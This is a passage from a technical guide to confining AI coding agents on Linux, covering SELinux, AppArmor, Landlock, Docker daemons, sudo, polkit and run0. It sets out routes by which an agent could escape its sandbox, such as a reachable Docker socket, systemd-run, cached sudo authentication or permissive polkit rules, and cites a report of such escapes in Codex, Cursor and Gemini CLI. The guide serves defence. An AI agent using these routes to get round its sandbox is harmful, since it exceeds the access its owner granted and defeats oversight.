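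Adding a fourth mechanism to the other three therefore helps when one of them has a gap in its rules, or when the addition blocks the system calls an attacker would use to reach faulty kernel code. It does not protect against a flaw in code that the agent must be able to use. The remedies for such a flaw are prompt kernel updates and, for agents that handle hostile material, a virtual machine, which has its own kernel.

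### SELinux labels and AppArmor profiles

File permissions on Linux are discretionary, meaning a file's owner can change them. SELinux and AppArmor add rules that the administrator or the distribution writes, and a program must satisfy both the permissions and these rules. The rules can restrict even a process running as root.

SELinux attaches a label to every process, file and socket. The most important part of the label is the type. One type might cover all processes in containers, and another the files in users' home directories. A policy lists what each type of process may do to each type of object, and the kernel refuses everything else. The label is stored with the file, so renaming a file does not change the rules that apply to it.

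AppArmor uses file paths instead. A profile normally attaches to a program by the path of its executable file and lists the paths that the program may read, write or execute, along with its permitted capabilities and network use. When the program starts another one, the profile determines whether the new program keeps the same profile, switches to a different one or runs unconfined. An agent's profile should keep its restrictions on the shell and everything the shell starts, since most of the agent's work happens there.

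SELinux or AppArmor can be active on a machine and still barely restrict the agent. On Fedora, SELinux normally assigns logged-in users a type with very few limits, and an agent started from their terminal inherits it. On Ubuntu, a program with no AppArmor profile generally runs unconfined. An administrator therefore needs to check the SELinux label or AppArmor profile of the agent process itself.

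SELinux and AppArmor can both control connections to Unix sockets. When a process connects to a named socket, SELinux checks whether it may write to the socket's file and whether it may connect to the type of process that is listening. It can therefore allow connections to the print service and refuse connections to a container daemon, even if their sockets are in the same directory. AppArmor controls named sockets through its ordinary file rules. Its separate rules for abstract sockets can specify the socket's name and the profile of the program at the other end, but some older kernels do not enforce these rules.

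The SELinux container policy on Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux blocks an ordinary container process from connecting to Docker's socket, even if the owner has shared the socket into the container and the file permissions allow access. Few defaults block delegated authority after somebody has deliberately granted it. The policy works only if the container software labels its containers. Podman does so by default on these systems, and Docker has a setting for it. People who need the socket often turn off labelling for the whole container, which also removes SELinux's protection for the host's files. A custom policy that makes an exception only for this connection would keep that protection.

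Docker's default AppArmor profile blocks writes to some sensitive kernel files but allows file access in general, so a container process can use a Docker socket that the owner has shared with it. An administrator has to write a stricter profile to block the connection with AppArmor.

### Rules that a process sets for itself

Writing a policy for SELinux or AppArmor requires root, but using Landlock does not. A sandboxing program can list the folders and network ports that the agent needs, apply the rules to itself and then start the agent, which inherits them. According to *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the process can add restrictions later but can never remove any. Landlock also cannot grant access, because an action has to satisfy every layer of Landlock rules, the file's permissions and any other security module in use.

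Like seccomp filters, Landlock requires a process to set no_new_privs unless it has CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Salaün warns against relying on that exception. A setuid program run by the process would then start with extra privileges and with restrictions its author never expected, which could make it a confused deputy.

Landlock originally controlled only files. Its developers have since extended it in numbered versions, and the newest one, described in October 2026, is version 12.

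| Landlock version | What it added | Linux release |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | TCP ports | 6.7 |
| 6 | Abstract Unix sockets, and signals to other processes | 6.12 |
| 9 | Named Unix sockets | 7.1 |
| 10 | UDP ports | 7.2 |
| 12 | Use of capabilities and namespaces | Probably later than 7.3 |

The changes Salaün submitted for Linux 7.3 in August 2026 included a new way to turn on no_new_privs but left out the capability and namespace rules, so many machines will lack those rules for some time.

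Version 9 of Landlock largely solves the problem that Claude Code's seccomp filter has with build tools. Unlike the filter, it can block connections to named sockets created outside the sandbox while allowing connections to those created by other programs inside it. A build tool could then reach its own helper but not a root daemon. The owner can also exempt a particular folder. Version 6 treats abstract sockets similarly but allows no exceptions.

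Version 12 addresses the dispute over user namespaces. Creating a user namespace requires no capability, so a rule about capabilities alone could not prevent it. Landlock's developers pointed out on the Linux kernel mailing list in July 2026 that the new namespace rule is Landlock's only control when a user namespace is created. A sandbox can forbid new namespaces, limit the capabilities that a process may use, or do both. Salaün recommends both, because either rule alone still leaves the process access to kernel code that it could not otherwise reach. The capability rule restricts the use of capabilities but doesn't remove them, so a listing of the process's capabilities may include one that Landlock blocks it from using. A deployer who relies on the listing could therefore think the sandbox is weaker than it is.

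Overestimating what Landlock blocks is more dangerous than underestimating it. Landlock's documentation recommends that programs check which Landlock version the kernel supports and leave out any restrictions that version lacks, so that they still run on older kernels. The same sandbox may therefore block named sockets on Linux 7.1 but allow them on Linux 7.0 without an error message. Landlock must also be enabled when the kernel starts. A deployer should check the supported Landlock version on the machine that will run the agent and test that the sandbox blocks a connection it is meant to block.

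Landlock also does not restrict files or connections that the process already had open. It cannot yet stop a process from changing a file's permissions or owner if the ordinary rules allow it. Many containers use an overlay file system, which combines several folders into one. A Landlock rule for one of the underlying folders does not apply to the combined folder, so the rule should name the folder that the agent will use.

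### Permission to connect and permission to ask

Each of these controls determines whether a process may connect to a daemon. They can restrict much less once the connection is open, because a request is a series of bytes whose meaning depends on the daemon. For example, the kernel can't distinguish a request to list containers from a request to start a new one.

D-Bus is a partial exception. Linux programs use this message system to send requests to many services, from network settings to software updates. A program usually connects to a central D-Bus daemon, which passes its messages on, so a kernel rule about that connection covers every service on the bus. To make finer distinctions, the SELinux and AppArmor projects added checks to the daemon, which reads each message's address before delivering it.

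| | SELinux | AppArmor | Landlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | Administrator or distribution | Administrator or distribution | The process itself or the program that starts it |
| Connecting to a named socket | By the labels of the socket file and the listening process | By the socket's path | By the socket's path, from version 9 |
| Connecting to an abstract socket | By the label of the listening process | By the socket's name and the other program's profile | Only sockets created inside the sandbox, from version 6 |
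| Sending a D-Bus message | By the labels of sender and receiver | By service, object and method | No separate rule |

AppArmor has the most detailed D-Bus rules of the three. For example, if the D-Bus daemon supports AppArmor, a profile can let an agent call the update service's method for listing available updates but block it from calling the method for installing a package. A profile that allows installation cannot specify which package, because the package's name is in the message body, which AppArmor's rules do not cover.

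A filtering proxy can sometimes fill this gap. Flatpak, a system for distributing desktop applications, places one between each confined application and D-Bus so that the application can contact only permitted services. A proxy for another daemon would have to parse that daemon's requests well enough to separate the harmless ones from the rest. It would also need updating whenever the daemon gained a new kind of request.

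SELinux and AppArmor can also confine the daemon. If the agent asks a confined print service to open the payroll folder, the kernel checks the service's label or profile and can refuse, even though the service runs as root. The agent's Landlock rules and seccomp filters do not apply to the daemon. Confinement works well for a daemon with a narrow job, but one that installs software or starts containers needs wide access to the host, so its policy has to allow most of what an agent could ask it to do.

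## Daemons that act as root on an agent's behalf

Docker relies on a daemon that normally runs as root. Ordinary users can ask this daemon to start containers, which makes it a simple example of delegated authority. The request can be as harmless as the test suggested in Docker's installation guide, which starts a container from an image (a packaged set of files) named hello-world. The container prints a message and exits.

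### A harmless request, step by step

Suppose a developer has user ID 1000 and belongs to the docker group. Her agent runs under the same account, in a sandbox that gives it no capabilities, turns on no_new_privs and applies a seccomp filter that allows Unix sockets. The sandbox has a private network namespace with no outside connection, but its directory tree includes Docker's socket because her build needs Docker. The agent runs the Docker client, which passes requests to the Docker daemon.

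| Step | Who acts, and as whom | What the kernel's mechanisms check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start the Docker client | Agent process, as user 1000 | The seccomp filter receives the call that starts a program. The client's file has to be in the agent's mount namespace, and mandatory access control can forbid running it. The call requires no capability. |
| 2. Connect to the daemon's socket | Docker client, as user 1000 | The filter receives the type of socket. The socket's file has to be in the mount namespace, and mandatory access control can refuse the connection. The call requires no capability. |
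| 3. Send the request | Docker client, as user 1000 | The filter receives the address and length of the data, but not its content. |
| 4. Accept the request | Docker daemon, as root | None of them examines what the agent asked for. The daemon applies its own rules. |
| 5. Download the image | Docker daemon, as root | The daemon's own privileges apply, in the host's network namespace. |
| 6. Set up the container | Docker daemon, as root | The kernel checks the daemon's capabilities and any SELinux or AppArmor rules for the daemon. |
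| 7. Print the message | The container's process, normally as root with few capabilities | The restrictions that the daemon placed on the container apply. |
| 8. Pass the message to the model | Docker client, as user 1000 | The filter receives a call that reads data from a socket. |

In step 2 the kernel also checks the socket's file permissions. Root owns Docker's socket, and members of the docker group may write to it. The agent process inherited the developer's group membership, so the connection succeeds. The daemon can then download the image in step 5 even though the agent has no network access.

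Because the container's process descends from the daemon, it has only the restrictions that the daemon gives it. These are fairly strict by default. Docker starts containers with a short list of permitted capabilities, so root in a container normally cannot load code into the kernel or mount file systems.

But the caller can ask for different settings. Docker lets a user share any host directory with a container, including the root directory, and the container can then change those files without restriction. The agent's seccomp filter cannot distinguish such a request from a harmless one.

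Mandatory access control on the daemon does not usually help either. Docker's default AppArmor profile applies to containers, not the daemon. A profile for the daemon exists, but Docker's packages for Debian and Ubuntu do not install it.

### What the docker group confers

Docker's installation guide warns that the docker group "grants root-level privileges to the user". People join it to avoid using sudo for every Docker command. Docker's security documentation advises that only trusted users should control the daemon. An agent that inherits a developer's group membership may not deserve that trust, even if the developer does. Inherited membership played a part in an incident with OpenAI's Codex.

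Permanent membership in the group gives every process in the user's login session access to the socket. The guide describes a narrower arrangement for single-user workstations, in which the group has a password but no members. When the developer needs Docker, she enters the password to open a new shell. Only that shell and the programs she starts from it can reach the daemon, so an agent she starts in another terminal cannot.

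This arrangement is easy to set up incorrectly. Removing someone from the group does not affect processes that are already running, so she has to sign out completely and sign in again, not just open a new terminal. Programs she leaves running in the background after closing the special shell also keep their access until they exit.

A group password mainly reduces accidental exposure. According to Docker, it "isn't a security boundary against malicious code running as your user". Such code could alter a script or a shell setting that the developer later uses from the special shell. Running the agent under a separate account that cannot write to the developer's files prevents this.

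### Other services with the same power

Several other container managers have a root daemon. LXD runs containers that each hold a complete Linux system, and membership of the lxd group gives much the same power as membership of the docker group. Incus, a fork of LXD, has one group for full control and another whose members can manage only their own restricted containers. Docker runs its containers through a second root daemon, containerd. Normally only root can use containerd's socket, but an administrator who withholds Docker's socket should check this one too.

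Podman normally works without a central daemon. It starts each container as a descendant of the command that the user ran, so a container started by an agent inherits the agent's restrictions. Podman also has an optional service that accepts requests over a socket. If root runs that service, access to its socket carries the same risk as access to Docker's socket.

The service manager is a more general case, because its job is to start programs. On most Linux distributions this is systemd, which runs as root and starts the machine's other daemons. According to Arch Linux's manual page for *systemd-run*, a user can use this tool to ask systemd to run a command as a temporary service. The command then runs in a clean environment with the service manager as its parent process, so it runs outside the caller's sandbox. The tool can also run the command in what systemd calls a scope, where the tool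 itself is the parent and the command inherits the caller's environment, including any sandbox.

The system's service manager normally checks with polkit before it accepts such a request from an ordinary user. Most distributions also run a separate service manager for each logged-in user, which accepts requests from that user's programs without that check. This second manager has no root privileges, but it runs outside the agent's sandbox with the developer's full access to her files, which may be all that an attacker wants. A sandbox can keep the agent from reaching it by leaving out the folder that holds the sockets of the user's own services and by blocking any other connection to those services.

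Package services install software for all users, and packages often include setup scripts that run as root. The risk of giving an agent access to such a service therefore depends on which packages it accepts. If the service accepts package files supplied by the caller, permission to install is close to root access. If it accepts only packages signed by the distribution, the agent can add software that the owner doesn't want but cannot easily run its own code as root. An owner whose agent needs more software should either let it install only signed packages or install the software in advance.

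In a cluster, the service may be on another machine. Programs control Kubernetes, which runs containers across many computers, through a network interface. They identify themselves with a token, which Kubernetes by default places in a file inside each group of containers it starts. The token allows little until an administrator gives its account more permissions. If those include permission to start new containers, an agent that can read the file can have the cluster start containers on machines where the agent has no account.

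An agent's requests to Kubernetes travel over an encrypted network connection, so none of the four Linux mechanisms can tell one from another. Kubernetes itself has to control which ones are allowed. The owner can turn off the automatic token for containers that don't need it, give an agent's containers their own account with few permissions, and set a cluster policy that refuses containers with wide access to the machine they run on.

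### Who should keep an agent away from the daemon

The makers of coding agents disagree about whether a reachable daemon is their responsibility. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a July report for the security company Pillar, found that the sandboxes of Codex, the code editor Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI let an agent reach a local Docker daemon that could do what the sandbox forbade. The tests were run on macOS, which has its own sandboxing system and where Docker normally runs its daemon in a virtual machine, so they do not measure how well any Linux sandbox works. The same pattern applies on Linux, where the daemon usually runs as root on the host itself.

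Cursor treated the problem as a flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that an agent in Cursor's automatic sandbox mode could use Docker to read and write the user's home directory and run commands with the user's privileges, without a further permission prompt. The entry covers Cursor for macOS before version 3.0.0, on machines with Docker Desktop and a tool for development containers. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10, or high. Pillar's summary marks the Docker issue as fixed for all three products, but the advisory it cites covers only Cursor.

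Cursor's view is reasonable, because a developer who chooses a sandboxed mode expects it to protect her home directory, and she did not agree to weaker protection by installing Docker, perhaps years earlier. She may not know that Docker and the sandbox interact. Cursor's developers can discover the problem once and fix it for every user, so that thousands of users don't each have to discover it themselves.

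Under the permission profiles described in OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex blocks local services by default, but a user who wants the agent to use Docker can allow its socket by path. The guide calls this "a local escape hatch for tools such as Docker" and advises using it sparingly. On this view, a user who allows the socket has chosen to give the agent access to the Docker daemon. Some agents need to build images, and if a sandbox never allowed it, people would turn the whole sandbox off.

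The argument depends on the user knowing which settings are in force. OpenAI's permission profiles are in beta and do not combine with Codex's older sandbox settings. If any configuration file that Codex loads contains the older settings, Codex usually applies those and ignores the profile, so a developer could write a careful profile that has no effect. She should confirm which system is active, then test that a sandboxed command cannot connect to the daemon.

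Google's case is that using access the default profile permits is not an escape, because Google tells users what the profile permits and never promised to block it. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* states that sandboxing "reduces but doesn't eliminate all risks" and recommends the most restrictive profile that allows the user's work. The default profile on macOS confines writes to the project folder but allows broad file reads and network access. The guide lists five other profiles, most of them stricter.

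Google gives instructions for sharing the host's Docker socket with a container that runs Gemini CLI, so that the program can start a second container beside it as a sandbox. The instructions explain how to line up the folder paths but don't mention that the socket gives the first container control of the host's Docker daemon. Anyone who follows them should make sure that the agent's commands run only in the second container and that the socket is absent there.

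The case for holding the maker responsible is strongest when a sandbox leaves a root daemon reachable by default, because the user has made no choice that could shift the responsibility to her. Once she has allowed a particular socket and the product has told her what that socket lets an agent do, OpenAI's position is more reasonable. Pillar sells software that monitors how agents interact with other programs on a machine, so it has a commercial interest in defining the danger broadly, but Cursor's decision to issue a fix is good evidence that this particular finding was real.

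### Withholding the socket

An agent that doesn't need containers should have no access to the daemon. The owner can run the agent under an account outside the docker group and keep the daemon's socket out of the sandbox's directory tree. Either measure blocks access if the other fails. For example, if somebody later shares the wrong folder with the sandbox, the socket's file permissions still prevent the agent from connecting.

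The owner should also check whether the daemon accepts requests over the network. Docker moved its control interface from a network port to a Unix socket in an early version, partly because a malicious web page could trick a browser into sending requests to the port. Administrators can still open a port for remote control, but Docker warns that a firewall that blocks other machines may leave the port open to containers on the same host. Docker therefore requires certificates that identify the caller, and current versions of the daemon refuse to start if someone opens the port without encryption. The owner must then also keep the certificate's private key away from the agent.

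An agent without access to Docker cannot build an image or start a test database. The developer can sometimes do this work herself before the session starts. If the agent only needs to use a database, she can start the container and let the agent connect to the database's port, which requires no access to Docker.

### Running the daemon without root

Docker's *Rootless mode* runs both the daemon and its containers in a user namespace, under an ordinary account. A caller with full control of the daemon therefore gets no root privileges on the host, barring a kernel flaw. An older option maps the container's root to an ordinary user ID on the host but leaves the daemon running as root, so it does much less to limit what a caller can do through the daemon.

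A rootless daemon still has all the privileges of the account that runs it. Suppose a developer runs one under her own account and confines her agent to a single project folder. If the agent can reach the daemon, it can request a container that mounts the rest of her home directory. The agent can therefore escape its sandbox, although rootless mode still protects the machine's other users. She would do better to run both under a separate account that can access only the project.

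Installing Docker's rootless mode does not remove a root daemon already on the machine. Docker recommends disabling the old daemon and deleting its socket, and warns that until then the user is still running Docker with root privileges. An agent in the docker group could keep using the old socket while its owner believed she had replaced it.

Some protections are weaker in rootless mode. According to Docker's *Troubleshooting* guide, rootless mode does not support AppArmor, and limits on memory and processor use work only with systemd and cgroup v2. Rootless mode also relies on unprivileged user namespaces, which critics object to because they expose kernel code. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, it needs an AppArmor profile that permits these namespaces. The packaged version includes that profile, but people who use the installation script have to add one themselves.

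Before Docker Engine 29.5, a rootless container set to share the host's network got only the daemon's private network namespace. It can now join the host's own namespace, where it can reach abstract sockets and services on the loopback device. Docker notes that this may be undesirable for security. Administrators who set up rootless mode under an earlier version may no longer have the old separation after upgrading.

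### Checking each request

Some owners want an agent to use only part of what the daemon offers, such as listing containers and reading their logs. Docker's normal access rules are "all or nothing", according to its *Access authorization plugin* documentation, since anyone who can reach the daemon can give it any command. An administrator can add an authorization plugin, a program that the daemon checks each request with. The daemon sends the plugin the caller's name and the request's type, address, headers and usually its body. The plugin then allows or refuses the request. If there are several plugins, all of them must allow it.

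The request body contains the settings for a new container, so a plugin that examines only the address can identify a request to create a container but cannot distinguish a harmless container from one that shares the host's files.

Docker passes a message body to a plugin only if the sender has labelled it as text or JSON. When a user opens a live session inside a container, the plugin receives the opening request but nothing that follows. An agent allowed to open such a session can therefore run anything that the container's own restrictions allow. If another user has given the container wide access to the host, the agent could use that access too. A policy has to specify which existing containers the agent may enter, as well as which new ones it may create.

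Plugins may also be unable to identify the caller. By default, Docker takes the caller's name from the certificate presented over an encrypted network connection. A local client on the Unix socket presents no certificate, so a plugin that depends on the name cannot apply different rules to the developer and her agent.

In March 2026, Docker's developers disclosed a flaw in the plugin system. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34040* advisory, a specially made request could cause the daemon to consult a plugin without forwarding the request body. The plugin might then approve a request it would have refused had it seen the body. The flaw affects only people who use plugins that inspect the body, and the advisory rates the likelihood of exploitation as low. Its severity is high (8.8 out of 10 in OSV's *CVE-2026-34040* (2026) entry) because a successful attacker can do whatever the plugin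 was meant to prevent.

The remedy is to update to Docker 29.3.1 or to a distribution package that contains the fix. Packaged fixes can take a while to arrive, and in June 2026 Debian's *CVE-2026-34040* page still listed the Docker packages in two older releases as vulnerable. For people who cannot update, Docker Scout advises against relying on plugins that inspect the body and recommends giving only trusted parties access to the interface. Restricting access this way removes most of the reason for having a plugin, which is to let in callers the owner does not fully trust.

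The advisory describes the flaw as an incomplete fix for one from 2024, so this was the second attempt at the same repair. Any design in which one program checks a request and another carries it out can fail if the two receive different data. A plugin can partly protect itself by refusing all requests to create or change a container when they arrive without a body.

A filtering proxy does similar work outside the daemon. It connects to the real socket, gives the agent a different one and forwards only the requests its rules permit. The owner can give each agent a separate socket, so the proxy can identify each agent even without certificates. The proxy reads requests directly, so it does not depend on the daemon to pass on the body, but it must interpret every request exactly as the daemon will. It also holds root-level authority over Docker while taking requests from an untrusted caller,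 so, like Hardy's compiler, it can be tricked into misusing its authority.

Codex's list of permitted sockets controls which daemon a command may contact but not what the command may ask it to do, so the list is not enough. A proxy that filters only by the address of a request is not enough either, unless it refuses all requests to create containers.

A helper program with a few fixed functions is easier to get right than a general filter. For example, it might start the project's test database with settings written by the owner, and accept only start and stop instructions from the agent. Docker's security documentation warns that a web server that creates containers for its users must check parameters carefully, or a malicious user may be able to make Docker create arbitrary containers. The same applies to a helper that acts for an agent, and a helper that takes no parameters avoids most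 of this difficulty.

### A separate daemon in a virtual machine

An agent that needs Docker's full functionality can have its own daemon. Docker's *Isolation layers* documentation describes a product that runs each agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel and Docker daemon. When the agent starts a container, the request goes to that daemon, and the agent has no connection to the host's daemon.

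Docker lets the agent use sudo inside the virtual machine. Access to the inner daemon also gives it root there, but the virtual machine contains little besides the agent's own work. Docker relies on the virtual machine's boundary for protection, not on separating privileges within it. For an agent that constantly builds and tests containers, this is better than filtering requests to the daemon, because nobody has to decide in advance which requests are safe.

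Running the agent in a virtual machine works only as long as the owner does not connect the virtual machine to other programs with authority on the host. In Docker's product, some local MCP servers run on the host, and any containers they start use the host's daemon. An owner who adds such a server should check what it does with Docker, since the agent can call the server as a tool.

The product also forwards the user's SSH agent by default. The user's login keys stay on the host, but any process in the virtual machine can use the SSH agent to log in to servers or sign data with those keys. The AI agent therefore has the user's access to those servers while the session lasts. Turning off the forwarding removes this access.

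The project folder can be another such connection. If the user shares it directly, the agent can write to files that her own programs later run on the host with her privileges, such as build scripts and Git commit hooks. Docker recommends reviewing the agent's changes as she would a stranger's contribution, and points out that Git's ordinary list of changes does not show hooks.

The user can instead have the agent work on a private copy of the repository inside the virtual machine. The original is then read-only to the agent, and nothing changes on the host until she fetches the agent's work. The agent can still read every file in the original folder, including password files that Git is set to ignore, so she should move those elsewhere before starting the agent.

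## Sudo rules, setuid programs and polkit

An agent without access to Docker may still be able to act as root, because Linux gives ordinary users two older ways to do administrative work. They can run a setuid program such as sudo, or send a request to a root daemon, which usually checks with polkit before acting. The newer run0 command is used like sudo but works through a daemon.

### How sudo decides

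Most setuid programs do one job. The passwd program, for example, needs root's privileges to write a user's new password to a file that the user cannot edit directly. Sudo is more general because it runs any command that its configuration file, sudoers, permits. The kernel gives sudo root's privileges when it starts, before it reads any rules, and sudo rather than the kernel then decides whether to run the command.

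Arch Linux's *SUDOERS(5)* gives the basic structure of a rule as "who where = (as_whom) what".

| Part of the rule | What it specifies | What a broad or missing entry means |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A user or group | A rule for a group covers everyone who joins it later |
| Where | The machines on which the rule applies | A rule for all hosts applies wherever someone copies the file |
| As whom | The account whose privileges the command gets | Root, if the author leaves this out |
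| What | The program's full path and perhaps its arguments | Any arguments, if the author lists none |

A sudo rule can let certain users run a specific command as root. For example, a hotel might let its receptionists restart the print service on the front-desk computers. If several rules match a command, sudo applies the last one in the file, even if an earlier one is more specific. A strict rule for an agent's account near the top of the file may therefore be overridden by a looser group rule further down.

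An agent process cannot use sudo rules to gain privileges if no_new_privs is on. The rules matter for agents with no sandbox, for single commands that a user lets run outside the sandbox, and for containers where the setting is off.

### Passwords and cached authentication

Sudo normally asks for the user's own password, not root's. An agent does not have that password unless somebody has left it in a file or an environment variable, so the prompt stops the agent from using the developer's sudo rules while she is away.

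The NOPASSWD tag removes the password prompt. Administrators often add it for unattended jobs, such as a nightly backup. If the backup job runs under the developer's account, her agent can also run the backup command as root, because sudo cannot distinguish the two. The tag also covers every later command in the same list until a PASSWD tag reverses it, so someone who later adds a command to the end of the list may make it passwordless without noticing.

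After a successful password check, sudo skips the prompt for five minutes by default, or 15 on Debian. Sudo keeps a separate record for each terminal session, so a password that the developer types in one window does not let an agent in another skip the prompt. An agent started from the same terminal can use the record if its commands still belong to that session. If the commands have no terminal, sudo ties the record to their parent process instead. An administrator can also configure a single record for all of a user's sessions, which lets any agent running under the developer's account skip the prompt for the same period after she types her password.

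Suppose an agent needs a missing library, and the developer types her password so that the agent can install it. If her sudo rule is broad, the agent may be able to run other commands as root for the next few minutes without another password, even though she may think she approved only the installation. An administrator can set this period to zero, which makes sudo ask every time. The developer can also install the library herself in a separate terminal, so the agent doesn't need sudo.

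### Why a rule for one command can grant more

A sudo rule that gives only a program's path lets the user run it with any arguments. Many administrative programs accept an argument that selects a configuration file or an output file, so the arguments can matter more than the program. A rule can instead list the exact arguments allowed or forbid arguments altogether.

Wildcards are harder to get right because sudo joins the arguments into one string before comparing them with the rule, so a wildcard can match a space and whatever follows it. In one of the manual's examples, a rule meant to let operators read certain log files also lets them read a file that only root should see. Since version 1.9.10, sudo has accepted regular expressions, which can limit the match to one file name. For anything complicated, Arch Linux recommends checking the arguments in a script instead.

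Allowing every command except the dangerous ones doesn't work, because sudo recognises an excluded program by its path and the same program can exist at another path. The manual calls such exclusions "advisory at best". A short list of permitted commands is much safer.

Even an exact rule controls only how a program starts. Many programs can launch others, which also run as root, and according to the manual it is often unworkable to avoid all such programs. Sudo's NOEXEC tag stops a program from starting others, using a seccomp filter on Linux. Its INTERCEPT tag makes sudo check each further program against the rules. Neither tag stops a program running as root from overwriting files.

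Sudo has a safer built-in command for editing system files, called sudoedit. It makes a temporary copy of the file, runs the editor under the user's own account and writes the changes back. The manual warns against granting this for a file in a directory that the user can write to, because the user could replace the file with a link to another one. Newer versions of sudo refuse such edits by default.

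Sudo rules that run project files are a particular problem with coding agents, because the agent's job is to edit those files. Suppose a rule lets the developer run a project's deployment script as root. If the agent can also use that rule, it can run any code it writes as root. Sudo can compare the script with a stored digest, which is a hash of its contents, but someone who can write to the file may be able to change it after the check. The script and any files it relies on should be in a directory that only root can change.

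Rules can also include an end date. This suits access that an administrator grants for one project, which otherwise tends to outlast it.

### The Codex firewall script

OpenAI once set up a container for Codex with a firewall that let it reach only OpenAI's own API. Configuring the firewall required root, but Codex ran under an ordinary account called node. OpenAI therefore added a passwordless sudo rule to the container image, which let node run the firewall script as root.

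This rule was fairly narrow because it covered only one script in a system directory, although it did not restrict the script's arguments. Its main weakness was that node kept permission to run the script for as long as the container existed, even though the setup needed root only once. The agent's commands ran as node, so the agent had that permission too. How much it could have done with it depends on the script.

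Bolin removed the rule in the pull request *fix* (2025). He considered it unnecessary because the launching script could tell Docker, from outside the container, to run the firewall setup as root. The change also removed sudo from the image and let only root read or run the firewall script. To test it, Bolin asked Codex to fetch OpenAI's website, and the connection failed as intended. He did not report that any agent had misused the old rule.

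A later version of OpenAI's launcher, *run_in_container.sh*, writes the permitted domains to a file that the node user can read but not change. It then runs the firewall setup and deletes the setup script before Codex starts.

The container still has the capability to administer its network because the setup needs it. Ordinary programs running as node do not receive this capability, but a setuid-root program in the container could. Removing sudo eliminated one such program. It also made no_new_privs practical for the whole container, since the setup no longer depends on a program gaining root's privileges. The later launcher does not enable no_new_privs, so an owner who copies the design should add it.

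The new arrangement still relies on delegated authority, because whoever launches the container needs access to the Docker daemon on the host. The agent inside the container does not have that access. Many sudo rules for agents probably exist for similar one-time jobs, which a launcher can finish before the agent starts.

### How polkit handles a request

Polkit lets daemons share one set of rules for deciding which requests to accept. Suppose an agent process on a developer's laptop asks a root daemon to change the computer's name. Arch Linux's *POLKIT(8)* describes the parts of the system, which would handle the request as follows:

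1. The agent process sends the request to the daemon, usually over D-Bus.
2. The daemon works out which "action" the request involves, in this case changing the computer's name, and asks polkit whether the caller may perform it.
3. Polkit identifies the caller's user, groups and login session, then tries the administrator's local rules. If none of them gives an answer, it uses the default from the action file that came with the daemon.
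4. If the answer depends on a password, polkit has a program in the user's session display a prompt. Polkit calls this program an authentication agent, though it has nothing to do with AI.
5. Polkit sends its decision to the daemon.
6. The daemon changes the name or refuses, and tells the agent process the result.

Polkit runs under its own account with few privileges. The daemon makes the change in step 6 with root privileges it already had, so setting no_new_privs on the agent process does not prevent the change.

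An action file can set separate defaults for three kinds of caller: those in an active session at the machine's own screen and keyboard, those in an inactive local session, and everyone else. Each default can allow the action, refuse it, or require either the user's own password or an administrator's. Active local sessions often get the most permissive default because a person is presumably sitting at the machine. An agent that the developer starts from a desktop terminal normally belongs to the same session, so it gets the same default. If she started it over SSH or ran it as a system service, polkit would normally apply the default for everyone else.

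Administrators override these defaults with local rules, which are short JavaScript functions. Polkit runs them in order of file name and uses the first result they return, whereas sudo uses the last matching rule. According to Arch Linux, applications and general-purpose distributions must never supply such rules, so any on an ordinary machine should be the administrator's own. One Arch Linux example lets everyone in an "admin" group manage user accounts without a prompt. If the developer belongs to that group, her agent can probably manage accounts too.

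Polkit can remember a successful password check for a short time, such as five minutes, and accept further requests from the same caller for the same action, even if the details differ. A developer who authenticates so that her agent can mount one drive might also approve a request to mount another. The manual advises against remembering the check when a rule depends on such details. Authorizing one action can also authorize others that it implies, as when one button unlocks a whole settings panel, so an administrator who relaxes an action should check what it implies.

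The password prompt protects the developer only if she understands what she is approving. The manual's example prompt names the disk to be formatted but not the program making the request. A developer working while an agent runs in the background could easily assume that she caused the prompt herself. For actions that an agent never needs, a rule that returns "no" is better than one that requires a password.

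Such a rule has to distinguish the agent from its owner. The simplest way is to give the agent its own account. An administrator can also run the agent as a system service, because polkit rules can test which system service a caller belongs to. Only root can create system services, so an ordinary program cannot pass as one by using its name. A rule can also test whether the service has no_new_privs turned on. In the manual's example, a service may manage user accounts only if this setting is on. The setting does not limit what the service can do with that permission.

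### Root without a setuid program

Since version 256, systemd has included run0, an alternative to sudo that does not use the setuid bit. According to the manual page *run0(1)*, it is another way to call systemd-run, so the service manager starts the command once polkit authorizes it.

| | sudo | run0 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the privileged command | Sudo, as a descendant of the caller | The service manager |
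| Where the rules are | The sudoers file | Polkit's action files and local rules |
| If the caller has no_new_privs | The command cannot run as root | The command can run as root if polkit agrees |
| The caller's seccomp filters and namespaces | Still apply to the command | Do not apply to the command |
| Where the user types her password | Usually the caller's terminal | Outside that terminal, if possible |

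For a person at a terminal, run0 is probably safer than sudo, because sudo has to protect itself from an environment that its caller controls, while run0 starts the command in a fresh one. This is a disadvantage when an agent uses run0, because the command also runs outside the agent's sandbox. By default, an administrator normally has to authenticate first. But if the administrator has written a polkit rule that lets the developer manage services without a password, an agent running under her account may be able to run commands as root even with no_new_privs on. Removing that rule prevents this, as does blocking the agent's access to the service manager and the D-Bus connection that leads to it.

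Administrators who disable setuid programs across a whole machine can still use run0. Polkit used to need a small setuid helper to check passwords. According to edu4rdshl.dev (2026), its developers have replaced the helper with a service that starts when a program connects to its socket. Disabling setuid programs removes a common source of serious bugs, but people and programs can still obtain root through daemons.

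Version 259 added the --empower option, which runs a command under the user's own account but gives it all available capabilities and polkit's permission for every action by default. The manual warns that the user's other processes have power over the privileged one, and advises against using the option if any of them might be malicious. A developer should therefore not use it while an agent is running under her account.

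### Permissive rules and faulty programs

Updates fix faulty programs but do not tighten permissive rules. Several faults in sudo and in udisks, a daemon that manages storage devices for ordinary users, have become public since mid-2025.

*CVE-2025-32463* (Miller, 2025) described a flaw that could give root to users with no sudo rule. Todd Miller, who maintains sudo, published a second advisory the same day, *CVE-2025-32462* (Miller, 2025), about a flaw in how sudo enforces the part of a rule that limits where it applies. Earlier that month, Ubuntu's *USN-7577-1* (2025) reported a flaw in libblockdev, a disk management library that the udisks daemon relies on. *Ubuntu alert USN-7578-1 (udisks2)* (Deslauriers, 2025) announced a matching update for the daemon.

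| Flaw | Cause | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
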